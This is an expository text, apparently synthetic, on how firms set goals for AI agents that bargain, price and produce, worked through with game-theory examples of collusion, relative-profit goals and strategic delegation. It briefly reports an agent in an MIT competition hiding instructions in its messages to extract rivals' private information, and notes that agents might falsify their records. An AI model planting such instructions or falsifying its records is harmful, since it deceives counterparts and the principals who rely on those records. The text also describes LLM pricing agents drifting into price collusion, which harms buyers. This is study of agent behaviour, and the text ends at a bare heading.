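# Goal specification and cooperation among autonomous agents acting for firms

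## Agents, firms and the games between them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a company's ordering system, without a person approving each step. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained first to predict text and then to follow requests. Firms have begun to use agents for commercial work such as collecting bids from suppliers, setting prices and negotiating terms, and the firm on the other side of the deal sometimes has an agent too. Two such agents may undercut each other, strike a bargain that suits both firms, or settle on prices that harm the firms' customers. The outcome depends on the goals the firms have given them, the models, the rules of the market and what each agent can expect of the other. Economists have long studied how one party can get another to act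 well on its behalf. Most of the vocabulary for describing interactions between agents comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Acting for a firm

The principal is the firm or person on whose behalf an agent acts. It gives the agent an instruction, also called a prompt, that sets a goal and limits on how to achieve it. For example, a firm might tell its agent to buy 500 pallets for delivery by Friday and pay no more than $12 each. The agent's tools determine what it can do. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had one of them run a small shop in its office, the agent had tools to write to a wholesaler, talk to customers over the office messaging system and keep notes on its cash balance. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would have been too long for the model to process at once.

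The agent also needs some authority to bind its principal. An agent that can accept a price by itself may commit the firm to paying it, while one that needs a manager to confirm every offer is only drafting. Under the ordinary rules for human agents, Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) explains, a principal answers only for acts within the agent's actual authority (what the principal granted) or its apparent authority (what the principal led others to believe it had granted). The scope of that authority is hard to define when the instruction is as general as "go make $1 million", and Hadfield and Koh say it is unclear whether users will be able to reliably control what an agent does within it. Firms are still working out how much authority to hand over, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports. One common-sense limit is to require a person's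 approval for purchases above a set amount. Anthropic is considering another idea, a digitally signed document that verifies the user's instructions and objectives and the rules the agent must follow, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) combined these parts on a small scale, with individual employees in place of firms. In December 2025 a Claude model interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Their answers went into their agents' instructions. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without asking anyone for consent. In the run that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees afterwards exchanged the actual goods. One participant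 ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic said it does not think agents should work without sign-off in real deployments.

Every agent in that market faced agents acting for other principals, unlike a team of agents dividing up one job. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by whether the agents are independent. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that jointly write one program have different roles but no separate objectives. Two sellers' agents may have identically worded objectives, to maximise their own firm's profit, but they are separate parties because each can pursue its objective at the other's expense. Such a counterpart may also try to cheat. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents from a competition held at MIT. According to Clubic's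 *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that pushed the other side into revealing private information.

### How far firms use agents

The most detailed figures come from Keelvar, which sells a platform where large companies invite suppliers to bid. Its founder reports them in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (Holland, 2026). Buyers' agents ran 90% of the bidding events in the three months to July 2026. Suppliers began responding through agents of their own in December 2025, in 74 of that month's events. By July 2026 the number had reached 1,420, about 8% of the month's total. The July count was nearly three times June's, and Holland prefers the three-month average of 668.

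These supplier agents are simpler than the word "agent" may suggest. The supplier writes its pricing logic once and the software applies it to each request, mostly in trades such as freight and parcel delivery where a rate card settles the price. Lee and colleagues' definition of autonomy excludes trading programs that only execute a fixed strategy, because the firms that wrote the strategy still make the decisions. The same seems true of much of this bidding. The count is therefore good evidence that machines now deal with machines in procurement, but it is weaker evidence that agents with discretion do so.

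Elsewhere, use appears to be at an early stage. Respondents to the survey in BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement* credited agents with speed and saved labour more often than with better negotiated terms. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing described business use of AI as in its infancy, according to The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents*. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also describes systems of several agents as in their infancy. According to that paper, current agents work well together when one can use another as a tool, but struggle when they must treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals.

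Most of the evidence on how agents for rival principals behave comes from simulations, in which researchers write the rules, assign LLMs the roles of buyers and sellers, and record what happens. Researchers can rerun a simulated market hundreds of times and change one sentence of the instructions, which they can't do in a real market. But Lee and colleagues find existing economic simulations relatively small and constrained, and Hadfield and Koh warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

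### Where a goal enters

An agent's goal depends on its model's training as well as on the firm's instruction. Developers first train the model to predict text, then adjust it with further examples and with rewards for behaviour they want. This training gives the model tendencies that it brings to any task. Hadfield and Koh compare a reward to a contract that cannot cover every case, and conclude that although agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The developer may also add its own standing instructions, usually hidden, to whatever the user writes.

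It is hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions. The office shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic both moved to newer models and rewrote the instructions, so comparing the two phases cannot separate the effects of these changes. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was better designed to do this. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. Clubic reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also told to make sure everybody went home with a book. The second group accepted a less-preferred book twice as often, so the wording changed the agents' conduct, but it barely changed the results. Ruthlessness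 added 0.02 points to the experiment's score, while running on the larger of two Claude models added 0.12. The larger model may simply bargain better, so the 0.12 is not necessarily evidence of a different goal.

The score used to judge an agent also helps set its goal. During training, the score shapes the model directly; afterwards, firms use it to decide which agents and instructions to keep. The score can differ from what the principal cares about. In Project Swap, each agent inferred a person's taste from a five-minute chat and ranked ten books accordingly. These rankings agreed with the people's own on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The bargaining score that Clubic quotes was based on Claude's rankings, so an agent could score well and still bring back a book that the person it represented would not have picked.

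The last influence is the situation, which includes the number of rivals, whether the agents will meet again, whether they can exchange messages, and what the platform forbids. The situation determines which conduct best serves an agent's existing goal rather than adding a new one, so the same instruction to maximise profit can require different conduct in two markets.

### Conflict, common interest and the cases between

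Game theorists classify situations by how far the parties' interests agree. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an introductory course, distinguishes fully cooperative settings, where whatever is good for one party is equally good for the others, from fully competitive or zero-sum ones, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive settings combine shared and conflicting interests. For example, a buyer's agent may be able to pay up to $60 for a part, while a seller's agent can accept anything above $40. Both have an interest in finding a delivery date that suits both warehouses. Once they are certain to trade, the choice between $49 and $51 is zero-sum. The negotiation as a whole is mixed-motive, because any price between $40 and $60 leaves both better off than no deal, but the buyer prefers a lower price and the seller a higher one.

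Most dealings between firms are of this mixed kind. Building agents that are simply friendly is unlikely to avoid the difficulty, because a firm will replace an agent that gives way to every counterpart. The Foundation grants that nothing compels an AI agent to be selfish, but points out that developers have a financial incentive to make agents strategic and hard to exploit.

To predict what happens in a mixed-motive situation, economists usually start from the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it is not necessarily good for the parties.

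### The example market

Two firms, A and B, sell the same product, and each has an agent that decides how much to produce. The price is 100 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If A makes *q* units and B makes *r*, A's profit is *q* × (90 − *q* − *r*). For now, each agent can choose only a low output of 22.5 units or a high output of 30. Each cell in the payoff table gives A's profit first, then B's.

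| | B makes 22.5 | B makes 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes 22.5** | 1,012.5 and 1,012.5 | 843.75 and 1,125 |
| **A makes 30** | 1,125 and 843.75 | 900 and 900 |

When both firms make 22.5 units, total output is 45, the price is 55, and each firm earns 45 per unit, or 1,012.5 in total. When both make 30, the price falls to 40 and each earns 900. If one makes 22.5 and the other makes 30, the price is 47.5; the firm making 30 earns 1,125 and the other earns 843.75.

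If B makes 22.5, A earns 1,125 by making 30 and 1,012.5 by making 22.5. If B makes 30, A earns 900 by making 30 and 843.75 by making 22.5. A does better with 30 in either case, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. Both therefore make 30 and earn 900 each, although each would have earned 1,012.5 if both had made 22.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game. If A and B aimed to beat each other instead of to earn money, the same market would be zero-sum.

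The two outputs are not arbitrary. If the firms may choose any quantity, A's best reply to an output of *r* is (90 − *r*)/2, and the only pair of outputs that are best replies to each other is 30 and 30, the market's Nash equilibrium. The low output is half of 45, which is what a single seller would make. So an agent told to maximise its firm's profit should make 45 units if the firm is alone in the market and 30 if it faces an equal rival, on exactly the same instruction. (With a free choice, 30 is no longer best whatever the other does: against 22.5 the best reply is 33.75.)

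Repeated play can give both agents a reason to keep output low. Suppose each agent makes 22.5 as long as the other has always done so, and switches to 30 for good after any breach. An agent that breaches by making 30 gains 112.5 in that round (1,125 instead of 1,012.5) and loses 112.5 in every later round (900 instead of 1,012.5). If the market continues after each round with probability *p*, the agent can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) later rounds, so the breach does not raise its expected profit if *p* is at least one half. Cooperation fails if both agents know which round is last. They have no future profit to lose in that round, so both make 30. A breach in the round before then carries no later penalty, so both make 30 in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

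Agents that seldom meet the same counterpart twice can get a similar effect from records of past behaviour. Hadfield and Koh cite the standard result that cooperation can survive among changing partners if each can see how the others behaved before and punish bad behaviour. They add that agents might erase or falsify their records, and that long memories also have drawbacks, such as everyone crowding towards the few agents with long, favourable histories.

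In the table, "cooperation" means that both agents hold output down. The table leaves out the buyers, who get 60 units at a price of 40 when output is high and 45 units at 55 when it is low. Their consumer surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, falls from 1,800 to 1,012.5. The two firms together gain 225, while their customers lose 787.5. If the agents reached this outcome by agreement, it would effectively be price-fixing, yet a study that reports only how often agents cooperated would count it as a success.

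Other cooperation helps people outside the deal. Suppose the two agents arrange to share delivery lorries, which cuts each firm's unit cost from 10 to 7, and keep competing as before. In the new equilibrium each firm makes 31 units, the price drops from 40 to 38, and each firm's profit rises from 900 to 961. Buyers and both firms gain, but a haulier who loses half the trips does not. An agent that considers only its own firm's profit would still prefer the cut in output, which adds 112.5, to the shared lorries, which add 61.

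## Own profit, joint profit and relative profit as goals

So far, each agent in the example market has counted only its own firm's profit. The firms can make the market either fully cooperative or zero-sum by changing only that objective, while the product, the buyers and the cost of 10 per unit stay the same.

### One market, three objectives

Let each agent maximise its own firm's profit plus θ (theta) times the rival's profit, where θ lies between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 the agent ignores the rival's profit, as before. At θ = 1 it gives the two firms' profits equal weight, so it maximises joint profit. At θ = −1 it maximises relative profit, which is its own firm's profit minus the rival's.

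With A making *q* units and B making *r*, as before, A's agent maximises

*q*(90 − *q* − *r*) + θ*r*(90 − *q* − *r*).

One more unit from A has three effects on this sum. It brings in the margin between price and cost, 90 − *q* − *r*. It also lowers the price by 1, which costs A an amount *q* on the units it was selling anyway. The same fall in price costs B an amount *r*, which A's agent multiplies by θ. The agent stops expanding when the three effects cancel out:

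90 − *q* − *r* − *q* − θ*r* = 0, so *q* = (90 − (1 + θ)*r*)/2.

B's agent faces the same problem, so if the two agents behave alike, *r* equals *q*. Substituting *q* for *r* gives 2*q* + (1 + θ)*q* = 90, so each firm makes 90/(3 + θ) units.

| Objective | θ | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit | 1 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
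| Own profit | 0 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Relative profit | −1 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 |

In the joint-profit row, where θ = 1, A's best reply is 45 − *r*, so any division of 45 units between the firms is an equilibrium. The agents would score just as well if A made 40 units and B made 5 as they would with an equal split, which is the obvious guess for identical firms. The firms would care about the difference, because A would earn 1,800 and B only 225. Even agents with the same objective may therefore need some way to agree on how much each firm produces.

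At θ = −1 the market is exactly zero-sum, because B's lead in profit is A's lead with the sign reversed. A's lead is (*q* − *r*)(90 − *q* − *r*), which multiplies out to (90*q* − *q*²) − (90*r* − *r*²). A's agent controls only the first bracket, which is largest at 45 units, so it makes 45 whatever B does and doesn't need to predict B's output. In *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) prove that every symmetric two-player game is zero-sum when each player maximises the difference in payoffs. They also show that the best choice doesn't depend on the rival's in any quantity-setting (Cournot) market with linear demand, such as this one.

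The firms' profits are still not zero-sum. The firms could earn 1,012.5 each by limiting output to 22.5 units each, but their agents would score that outcome as a tie, the same as earning nothing at 45 units each. Changing the agents' goal from own profit to relative profit reduces the firms' combined profit by 1,800 and gives neither firm a lead over the other.

Buyers do best under the relative-profit objective. They get 90 units at cost, and their surplus is more than double their surplus under own profit and four times that under joint profit. The total surplus of firms and buyers also rises, from 3,037.5 under joint profit to 3,600 under own profit and 4,050 under relative profit. A competition authority might be quite happy with the relative-profit agents, though a firm would regard them as a failure.

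This result is tidier than it would usually be because of two features of the example. First, the products are identical. If an extra unit from B lowered A's price by only half as much as an extra unit from A, agents pursuing relative profit would still make 45 units each, but the price would stay 22.5 above cost and profits would be about a fifth lower than under own-profit goals, instead of zero. Second, the firms cannot help each other in a way that also helps buyers. Sharing delivery lorries, as in the earlier example, would leave the difference between the firms' profits at zero, so an agent pursuing relative profit has no reason to arrange it. Buyers would then pay 10 instead of 7.

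Duersch and colleagues give an example with no buyers. Two players each choose one of two options. If both choose the first, each gets 4, and if both choose the second, each gets nothing. If they choose differently, the one who picked the second option gets 2 and the other gets 1. A player who wants the highest payoff always picks the first option. A player who wants to be ahead picks the second, because it gives them a lead of 2 to 1 if the other player picks the first. If both players want to be ahead, both get nothing, and nobody else gains.

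### How a firm sets a relative goal without meaning to

Several ordinary ways of setting targets have much the same effect as telling an agent to give up profit to hurt a rival, though few firms would give that instruction.

Market share is the simplest case. Shares add up to 100%, so every point A gains comes from B. In the example market, an agent whose goal is to maximise A's share can always raise it by producing more, and the goal does not rule out selling below cost. If the firm adds that the agent must not make a loss, the agent raises output until the price falls to 10. If B's agent has the same instruction, total output reaches 90 and both firms earn nothing, as in the bottom row of the table, though they may split the output unevenly.

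A firm can avoid this by naming profit as the goal. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic procedure rewrote the instructions of pricing agents over several rounds, and its first revision told them to optimise realised profit, "not revenue or share". That goal makes sense for the seller, but as the paper's title indicates, the optimised instructions led to stable collusion, which does not benefit buyers.

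Rankings and bonuses can have a similar effect. About 43% of S&P 500 companies use incentives based on performance relative to other firms, according to research that Han (2021) cites in *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*. When demand falls across an industry, comparing managers with their peers avoids penalizing them for losses that no manager could have prevented. The comparison is harmless if the firm is one of hundreds, because it can do little to its peers' profits. In a market with two or three sellers, the firm has more influence, and a manager with such a bonus may prefer an agent that reduces a rival's profit, even if nobody has instructed the agent to do so.

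Selection can produce the same result without any relative goal. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) examined the conjecture, which he attributes to Friedman, that firms survive as if they maximised profit, and showed that it need not hold when firms have market power. If both firms in the example market start at 30 units and 900 in profit, and A raises its output to 36, the price falls to 34. A's profit drops by 36 to 864, and B's drops by 180 to 720. If the less profitable firm is the one that closes, A has improved its chances of survival by lowering its own profit. Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful".

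Imitation leads to the same outcome. Suppose B's manager sees that A earned more and copies its 36 units. Both now earn 648. If one of them then tries 40, it earns 560 against the other's 504, and the other has reason to copy again. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that sells more earns more, since both have the same margin. Below cost, the firm that sells less loses less, so copying pulls output back down. The process settles at 45 units each, where neither makes any profit. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, proved a general version of this result for firms that tend to copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment. In the Walrasian outcome, each firm takes the price as given and the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

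Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) showed in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that a tiny difference in fixed costs can break the proof. A firm with slightly lower fixed costs may earn the most even after choosing a worse output, and the others will copy that choice. They then ran the market with 45 students in groups of three. The students did not know how their payoffs depended on output, but after each of 60 rounds they saw what the other two had chosen and earned. Profits were about 40% below the Nash level whether or not one seller had a cost advantage, and the most common choice was the output that drives profit to zero. This is good evidence that people compete harder when they can see their rivals' results. Agents built on language models might respond differently to the same information.

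A firm choosing among several agents should therefore pay attention to how it tests them. If each agent trades separately against the same rival, the top earner in the example market is the one that produces 30 units when the rival produces 30. If the agents trade against each other in a single market, the top earner is the one that produces the most, and the firm may deploy an agent that beats the other candidates but loses money.

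Han tested a related idea on pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error. Each algorithm learned from samples of its stored past rounds, and Han varied which rounds it sampled most. The algorithms learned to charge the Nash equilibrium price when they concentrated on choices after which rivals had rarely out-earned them. They tended towards supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the one-shot Nash equilibrium, when they concentrated on choices after which rivals had often done better. Han's explanation is that high prices survive only if sellers tolerate being undercut occasionally while they learn.

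Every algorithm in this experiment was rewarded for its own profit. Relative performance mattered only in choosing which experience to learn from, but that was enough to change the price. Prices did not fall to cost, as they would have with identical products under a full relative-profit objective. Other factors also affected the price. More sellers made high prices harder to reach, and one of the two learning methods settled on the Nash price when it sampled past rounds evenly.

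### The goal in the instruction and the goal in the conduct

One can also calculate θ from the two firms' outputs. The value that would make A's output its best reply is θ = (90 − 2*q* − *r*)/*r*. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used this method on agents running on Google's Gemini Pro model. Their market has the same form as the example, with 15 in place of 90, so each firm produces 5 units at the Nash equilibrium and 3.75 when joint profit is maximized.

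Both agents opened with an output of 5, which implies that they put no weight on the rival's profit (θ = 0). In the second round one dropped to 4 (θ = 0.4) while the other stayed at 5. The other soon cut its output too, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75, as if each valued the rival's profit as much as its own (θ = 1). This cooperation broke down near the end, when one agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9 (θ = 0.6) and played its best reply in the last round (θ = 0).

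The basic objective in the prompts was the agent's own total payoff over all rounds, so a fitted θ of 1 doesn't show that an agent had adopted joint profit as its goal. An agent that valued the rival's profit would have kept to 3.75 in the last round as well. The late collapse in cooperation suggests that the agents cooperated mostly for the sake of their own later profits, although Yao and colleagues attribute much of the cooperation to reasoning about fairness in the agents' written working.

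The results of Yao and colleagues also depended on the prompts. Agents cooperated when they had a goal spanning several rounds and context showing that the game was not zero-sum. In a companion game about bidding for a shared resource, the prompt even stated that lowering their bids together would benefit all the agents. When they were prompted to seek the best result in the current round only, the agents played the Nash equilibrium. The paper's "social optimum" is the highest total payoff for the agents alone. In a market for goods, this outcome corresponds to the row of the table in which buyers do worst.

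Other experiments found a similar gap between instruction and result. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), pairs of GPT-4 agents told to maximise profit cut output until average prices were between 110% and more than 180% of the Nash price. The models settled on the Nash output when their opponents played it or a best reply. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that prices in markets with only LLM agents ended up between the one-shot Nash price and near the monopoly price, depending on how the agents were set up. An own-profit objective is therefore compatible with either of the top two rows of the table, and what keeps prices high over time is largely separate from the objective.

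In theory, a relative-profit objective leaves less room for this drift. An agent whose only goal is to out-earn its rival gains nothing from mutual restraint, now or later, because neither gets ahead when both hold back. According to an abstract posted by Sokol, the economists Toshihiro Matsumura and Noriaki Matsushima found more generally that adding relative performance to firms' objectives makes collusion less stable.

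### Goals that nearly coincide

In the example market, agents whose goals are close to maximizing joint profit do almost as well as agents that maximize it exactly. If each agent weights the rival's profit at 0.9 instead of 1, it makes about 23.1 units instead of 22.5, and each firm's profit falls by less than 1 from 1,012.5.

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) constructed a case in which agents that each maximize their own payoff lead to a disastrous outcome. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each sets the quality of its own part as a whole number from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and people want it to be as good as possible. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one. If the parts are equally good, each agent gets half the bonus.

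Suppose the other agent chooses quality *n*. Matching it earns *n* + 2. Going one step lower reduces the quality of the service by 1 but earns the full bonus, for a total of (*n* − 1) + 4, or *n* + 3. Going higher earns only *n*, because the other agent's part limits the quality of the service. The best reply is therefore one step below the other agent, unless that agent is already at 0. If both start at 7, where each earns 9, one agent does better by dropping to 6, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on until both reach 0 and can go no lower. There each earns 2, and an agent that raised its quality alone would earn nothing. Both agents choosing 0 is the only equilibrium, and it is the worst possible result for the people using the service. Game theorists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma.

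Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding more quality levels brings the goals as close together as one likes. A bonus of 4 may not seem like a small misalignment on a scale of 7, but with levels from 0 to 7,000 it is less than a tenth of one percent of the scale, and the agents still end at 0.

The result depends on the bonus being a fixed prize for choosing a lower quality than the other agent, by any amount. Moving from a tie to one step below gains an agent half the bonus and loses it one step of quality, so undercutting is worthwhile whenever half the bonus is larger than the step. With a bonus of 1 and steps of 1, matching at 7 gives each agent 7.5, while dropping to 6 gives the agent that drops 7, so both can stay at the top. They can also stay there if the bonus grows with the gap, say by half a point for each step below the other agent, because a lower choice then always loses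 more than it gains. Low-quality equilibria still exist in these versions, but they are no longer the only ones.

The weakest-part rule keeps the agents at 0 once they get there. If the service's quality were instead the average of its two parts, an agent whose rival chose 0 would get 3.5 by choosing 7 and only 2 by also choosing 0, so it would move away from 0.

Weighting a rival's profit by θ changes an agent's objective smoothly, and in the example market the effects are smooth too. A prize for coming first adds a jump to the objective, because even the narrowest lead earns the whole prize. A firm that gives two agents a shared goal and adds a small reward for whichever finishes ahead may create something close to the Traveler's Dilemma, especially if an agent can get ahead by doing slightly less of the shared work.

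This is a theoretical argument about agents that maximise their own payoff. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms to reach the bad equilibrium, but the Gemini agents in Yao and colleagues' market moved away from the Nash equilibrium when they had several rounds to play. Agents that meet repeatedly might do much better than the worst outcome, but agents that meet only once lack that protection.

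Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the agents in the example may not be misaligned at all, because each could be perfectly faithful to a different group of people whose interests conflict slightly. For instance, two suppliers might each make half of a product, and each might save a little if its half is the worse of the two. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* distinguishes problems of control, where an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where agents fail to work well together. If an agent pursues market share for a firm that wants profit, the firm has a control problem and can fix it by changing the instruction. The two suppliers have a cooperation problem, which making their agents more obedient would not solve.

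## Goals chosen to influence a rival

A firm that wants profit may deliberately tell its agent to pursue something else, though such a mismatch is usually a mistake. If the rival's agent knows about this goal and adjusts to it, the firm can earn more profit than if it had told its own agent to maximise profit. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers published an early version of the argument in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, worked out what happens when every firm in a market does this.

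### An agent told to value sales

Fershtman and Judd wrote about owners and managers, but their argument needs only an agent that pursues whatever goal it receives. The owners of two firms simultaneously choose their managers' goals. The managers then see both goals and compete. Each manager maximises α times the firm's profit plus (1 − α) times its sales revenue, and the owner may choose any α, even a negative one.

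In the example market, where a unit costs 10 to make, this mixture equals (price − 10α) × output. An agent with α = 1 counts the true cost of 10, while one with α = 0 maximizes revenue as if production were free.

The owner's choice of α depends on how the rival responds. If A makes one more unit, the best reply of B's agent is to make half a unit less. Total output rises by only half a unit, so the price falls by 0.5 instead of 1. A's owner therefore wants A to increase output until the margin over true cost falls to half of A's output. A's agent takes B's output as given, so it stops earlier, when the margin it counts equals A's full output. The owner can make the agent produce more by lowering the cost that the agent counts.

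If both owners do this and each firm makes *q* units, the price is 100 − 2*q* and the owners' condition is 90 − 2*q* = *q*/2, so each firm makes 36 units and the price is 28. An agent will stop at 36 only if it counts the cost of each unit as 28 − 36 = −8, which corresponds to α = −0.8. A firm could get the same conduct by telling the agent to maximise revenue plus 8 per unit sold.

Suppose each firm can choose only between a plain profit goal and this sales goal. The table gives the firms' true profits, A's first.

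| | B's agent values profit | B's agent values sales |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent values profit** | 900 and 900 | 576 and 1,008 |
| **A's agent values sales** | 1,008 and 576 | 648 and 648 |

When only A chooses the sales goal, its agent makes 42 units, B's agent cuts back to 24, and the price is 34. A gains 108 and B loses 324, which leaves B with 576. B would earn 648 by choosing the sales goal too, so both firms choose it and earn 648 each. They would have earned 900 each if neither had chosen it. The choice of goals is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, which the firms play before their agents act. Buyers benefit when both firms choose the sales goal, because the price drops from 40 to 28 and their surplus rises from 1,800 to 2,592.

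A more ordinary goal can create the same temptation. If A told its agent to maximise revenue while B's agent maximised profit, A would earn about 978.

This effect requires a small number of sellers. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and Fershtman and Judd prove that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. With ten firms in the example market, each would have its agent act as if a unit cost about 2. With a hundred firms, that figure would be about 9.

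Firms could also escape the dilemma by giving up some flexibility. If A ordered its agent to make exactly 30 units, no goal that B chose could make that agent cut back, and B's best output would also be 30. Fershtman and Judd accept that this outcome, in which each firm earns 900, is an equilibrium when such orders are possible and demand is certain. But they object that owners hire managers to respond to conditions the owners can't observe. A firm may likewise want its AI agent to react to changes in demand, but giving the agent that discretion also lets a rival influence what it does.

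### When firms compete on price

The advice to the owner reverses if the agents set prices for products that are similar but not identical. Suppose A sells 70 − 3*p* + 2*s* units when it charges *p* and B charges *s*. B's demand has the same form, and each unit again costs 10. If both agents maximise profit, each charges 25 and each firm earns 675.

In this market, when A raises its price, B's agent raises its own by a third as much, so A's owner now gains from a less aggressive agent. In equilibrium, each owner has its agent act as if a unit cost 14, for example by telling it to maximise profit after an internal charge of 4 per unit. Here are the firms' true profits, rounded.

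| | B's agent counts a cost of 10 | B's agent counts a cost of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent counts a cost of 10** | 675 and 675 | 744 and 686 |
| **A's agent counts a cost of 14** | 686 and 744 | 756 and 756 |

Each firm earns more by making its agent less aggressive, whatever the other does, and this time both are better off when both do it. Buyers pay 28 instead of 25. That is still well below the 40 that would maximise joint profit, but the firms have moved towards it without any agreement. Sklivas also found that delegation brings quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

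A firm that misjudges its market can therefore reduce its own profit. The instruction to maximise revenue raised A's profit from 900 to 978 in the quantity market, but here it would cut A's profit from 675 to about 545, because B's agent would respond to A's low price by lowering its own.

Many commercial agents set or negotiate prices, so the softening result may be more relevant to them than the better-known result about aggressive sellers. Both results depend on the products and on which decision the agent makes first. Fershtman and Judd describe a mixed case in which one firm sets its price and the other its quantity. One owner would then want an aggressive manager and the other a restrained one.

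Bargaining offers a similar advantage to a firm that distorts its agent's goal. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often wants a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principal, and that a firm can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human's. If a buyer would pay up to $60 for a part, a seller would accept anything above $40, and their agents split the difference, the price is $50. If the buyer tells its agent that the part is worth only $52, and the seller's agent believes this is the limit, the price drops to $46. The seller can respond by telling its own agent that the part costs $48, which brings the price back to $50. But if the buyer goes down to $48 and the seller up to $52, no price satisfies both agents, and the firms lose a deal worth $20 to them jointly. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of "race to the bottom".

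### Whether the rival can see the goal

In the quantity market, A's gain from the sales goal came entirely from B's reaction. If A sets the goal in secret, B's agent expects A's agent to maximise profit, so it makes 30 units. A's agent makes 39, the price falls to 31, and A earns 819, which is 81 less than it would have earned if its agent had maximised profit.

If A announces the sales goal and B believes it, B's agent makes 24 units. A can then earn more by bluffing: if it has privately told its agent to maximise profit, the agent makes 33 units and earns 1,089, rather than the 1,008 it would earn by carrying out the announcement. Maximising profit is A's best private instruction whatever B does. B's owner can work this out, and so has no reason to believe the announcement. If neither firm can see the other's instruction, each again makes 30 units and earns 900. In 1991 Michael Katz examined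 what contracts can achieve when rivals cannot observe them.

Fershtman and Judd avoid the problem by assuming that managers' contracts are "infrequently altered" and that managers learn one another's incentives from repeated play. An AI agent's instructions, by contrast, are private text that a firm can rewrite between rounds of bidding without anyone outside noticing. A rival may still learn something from the agent's conduct. If A's agent has made 42 units every week for a year, B's agent has good reason to plan for 42 next week. But an agent that knows its rival learns this way might overproduce for a while to build a reputation, whatever its goal is.

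A firm's choice of agent may be a more credible signal than its prompt. Fershtman and Judd observe that an owner who wants aggressive advertising can hire managers known to favor it instead of writing the incentive into their contracts. Similarly, a firm might use a language model with a public reputation for hard bargaining, but the firm would have to prove that it was running that model and hadn't told it to be gentle.

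Disclosure could in principle solve this. A digitally signed record of an agent's instructions, which Anthropic has proposed, would let a counterpart check what a firm had told its agent. The firm could still issue new instructions later, so a disclosed goal works as a commitment only if changing it carries some delay or penalty. The instructions also don't fully determine how the agent will behave. A rival who had read the GPT-4 agents' instruction to maximise profit would not have expected them to cut output together.

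Requiring firms to disclose their agents' goals can help or hurt buyers, depending on how the firms compete, so a regulator concerned with buyers should be careful about doing so. In the example quantity market, visible goals lower the price from 40 to 28. In the price market, they raise it from 25 to 28, because A's agent gains nothing from restraint that B doesn't know about.

If agents can read each other's instructions before they act, a firm can make its agent's instruction depend on what the rival's says. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program. In the market with the sales goal, each firm could tell its agent to maximise profit if the rival's instruction is identical to this one, and to value sales otherwise. If both firms did this, each would earn 900. A firm that submitted anything else would face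 a rival agent that values sales and would earn at most 648, so neither has a reason to change. The firms could form a cartel and earn 1,012.5 each by replacing "maximise profit" with "make 22.5 units".

This arrangement is fragile because it requires identical text, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different organisations' agents may need different code. They describe a more robust program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs could simulate each other many layers deep, but eventually one layer cooperates unconditionally, and all the layers above it copy that choice.

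### Changing both agents' goals at once

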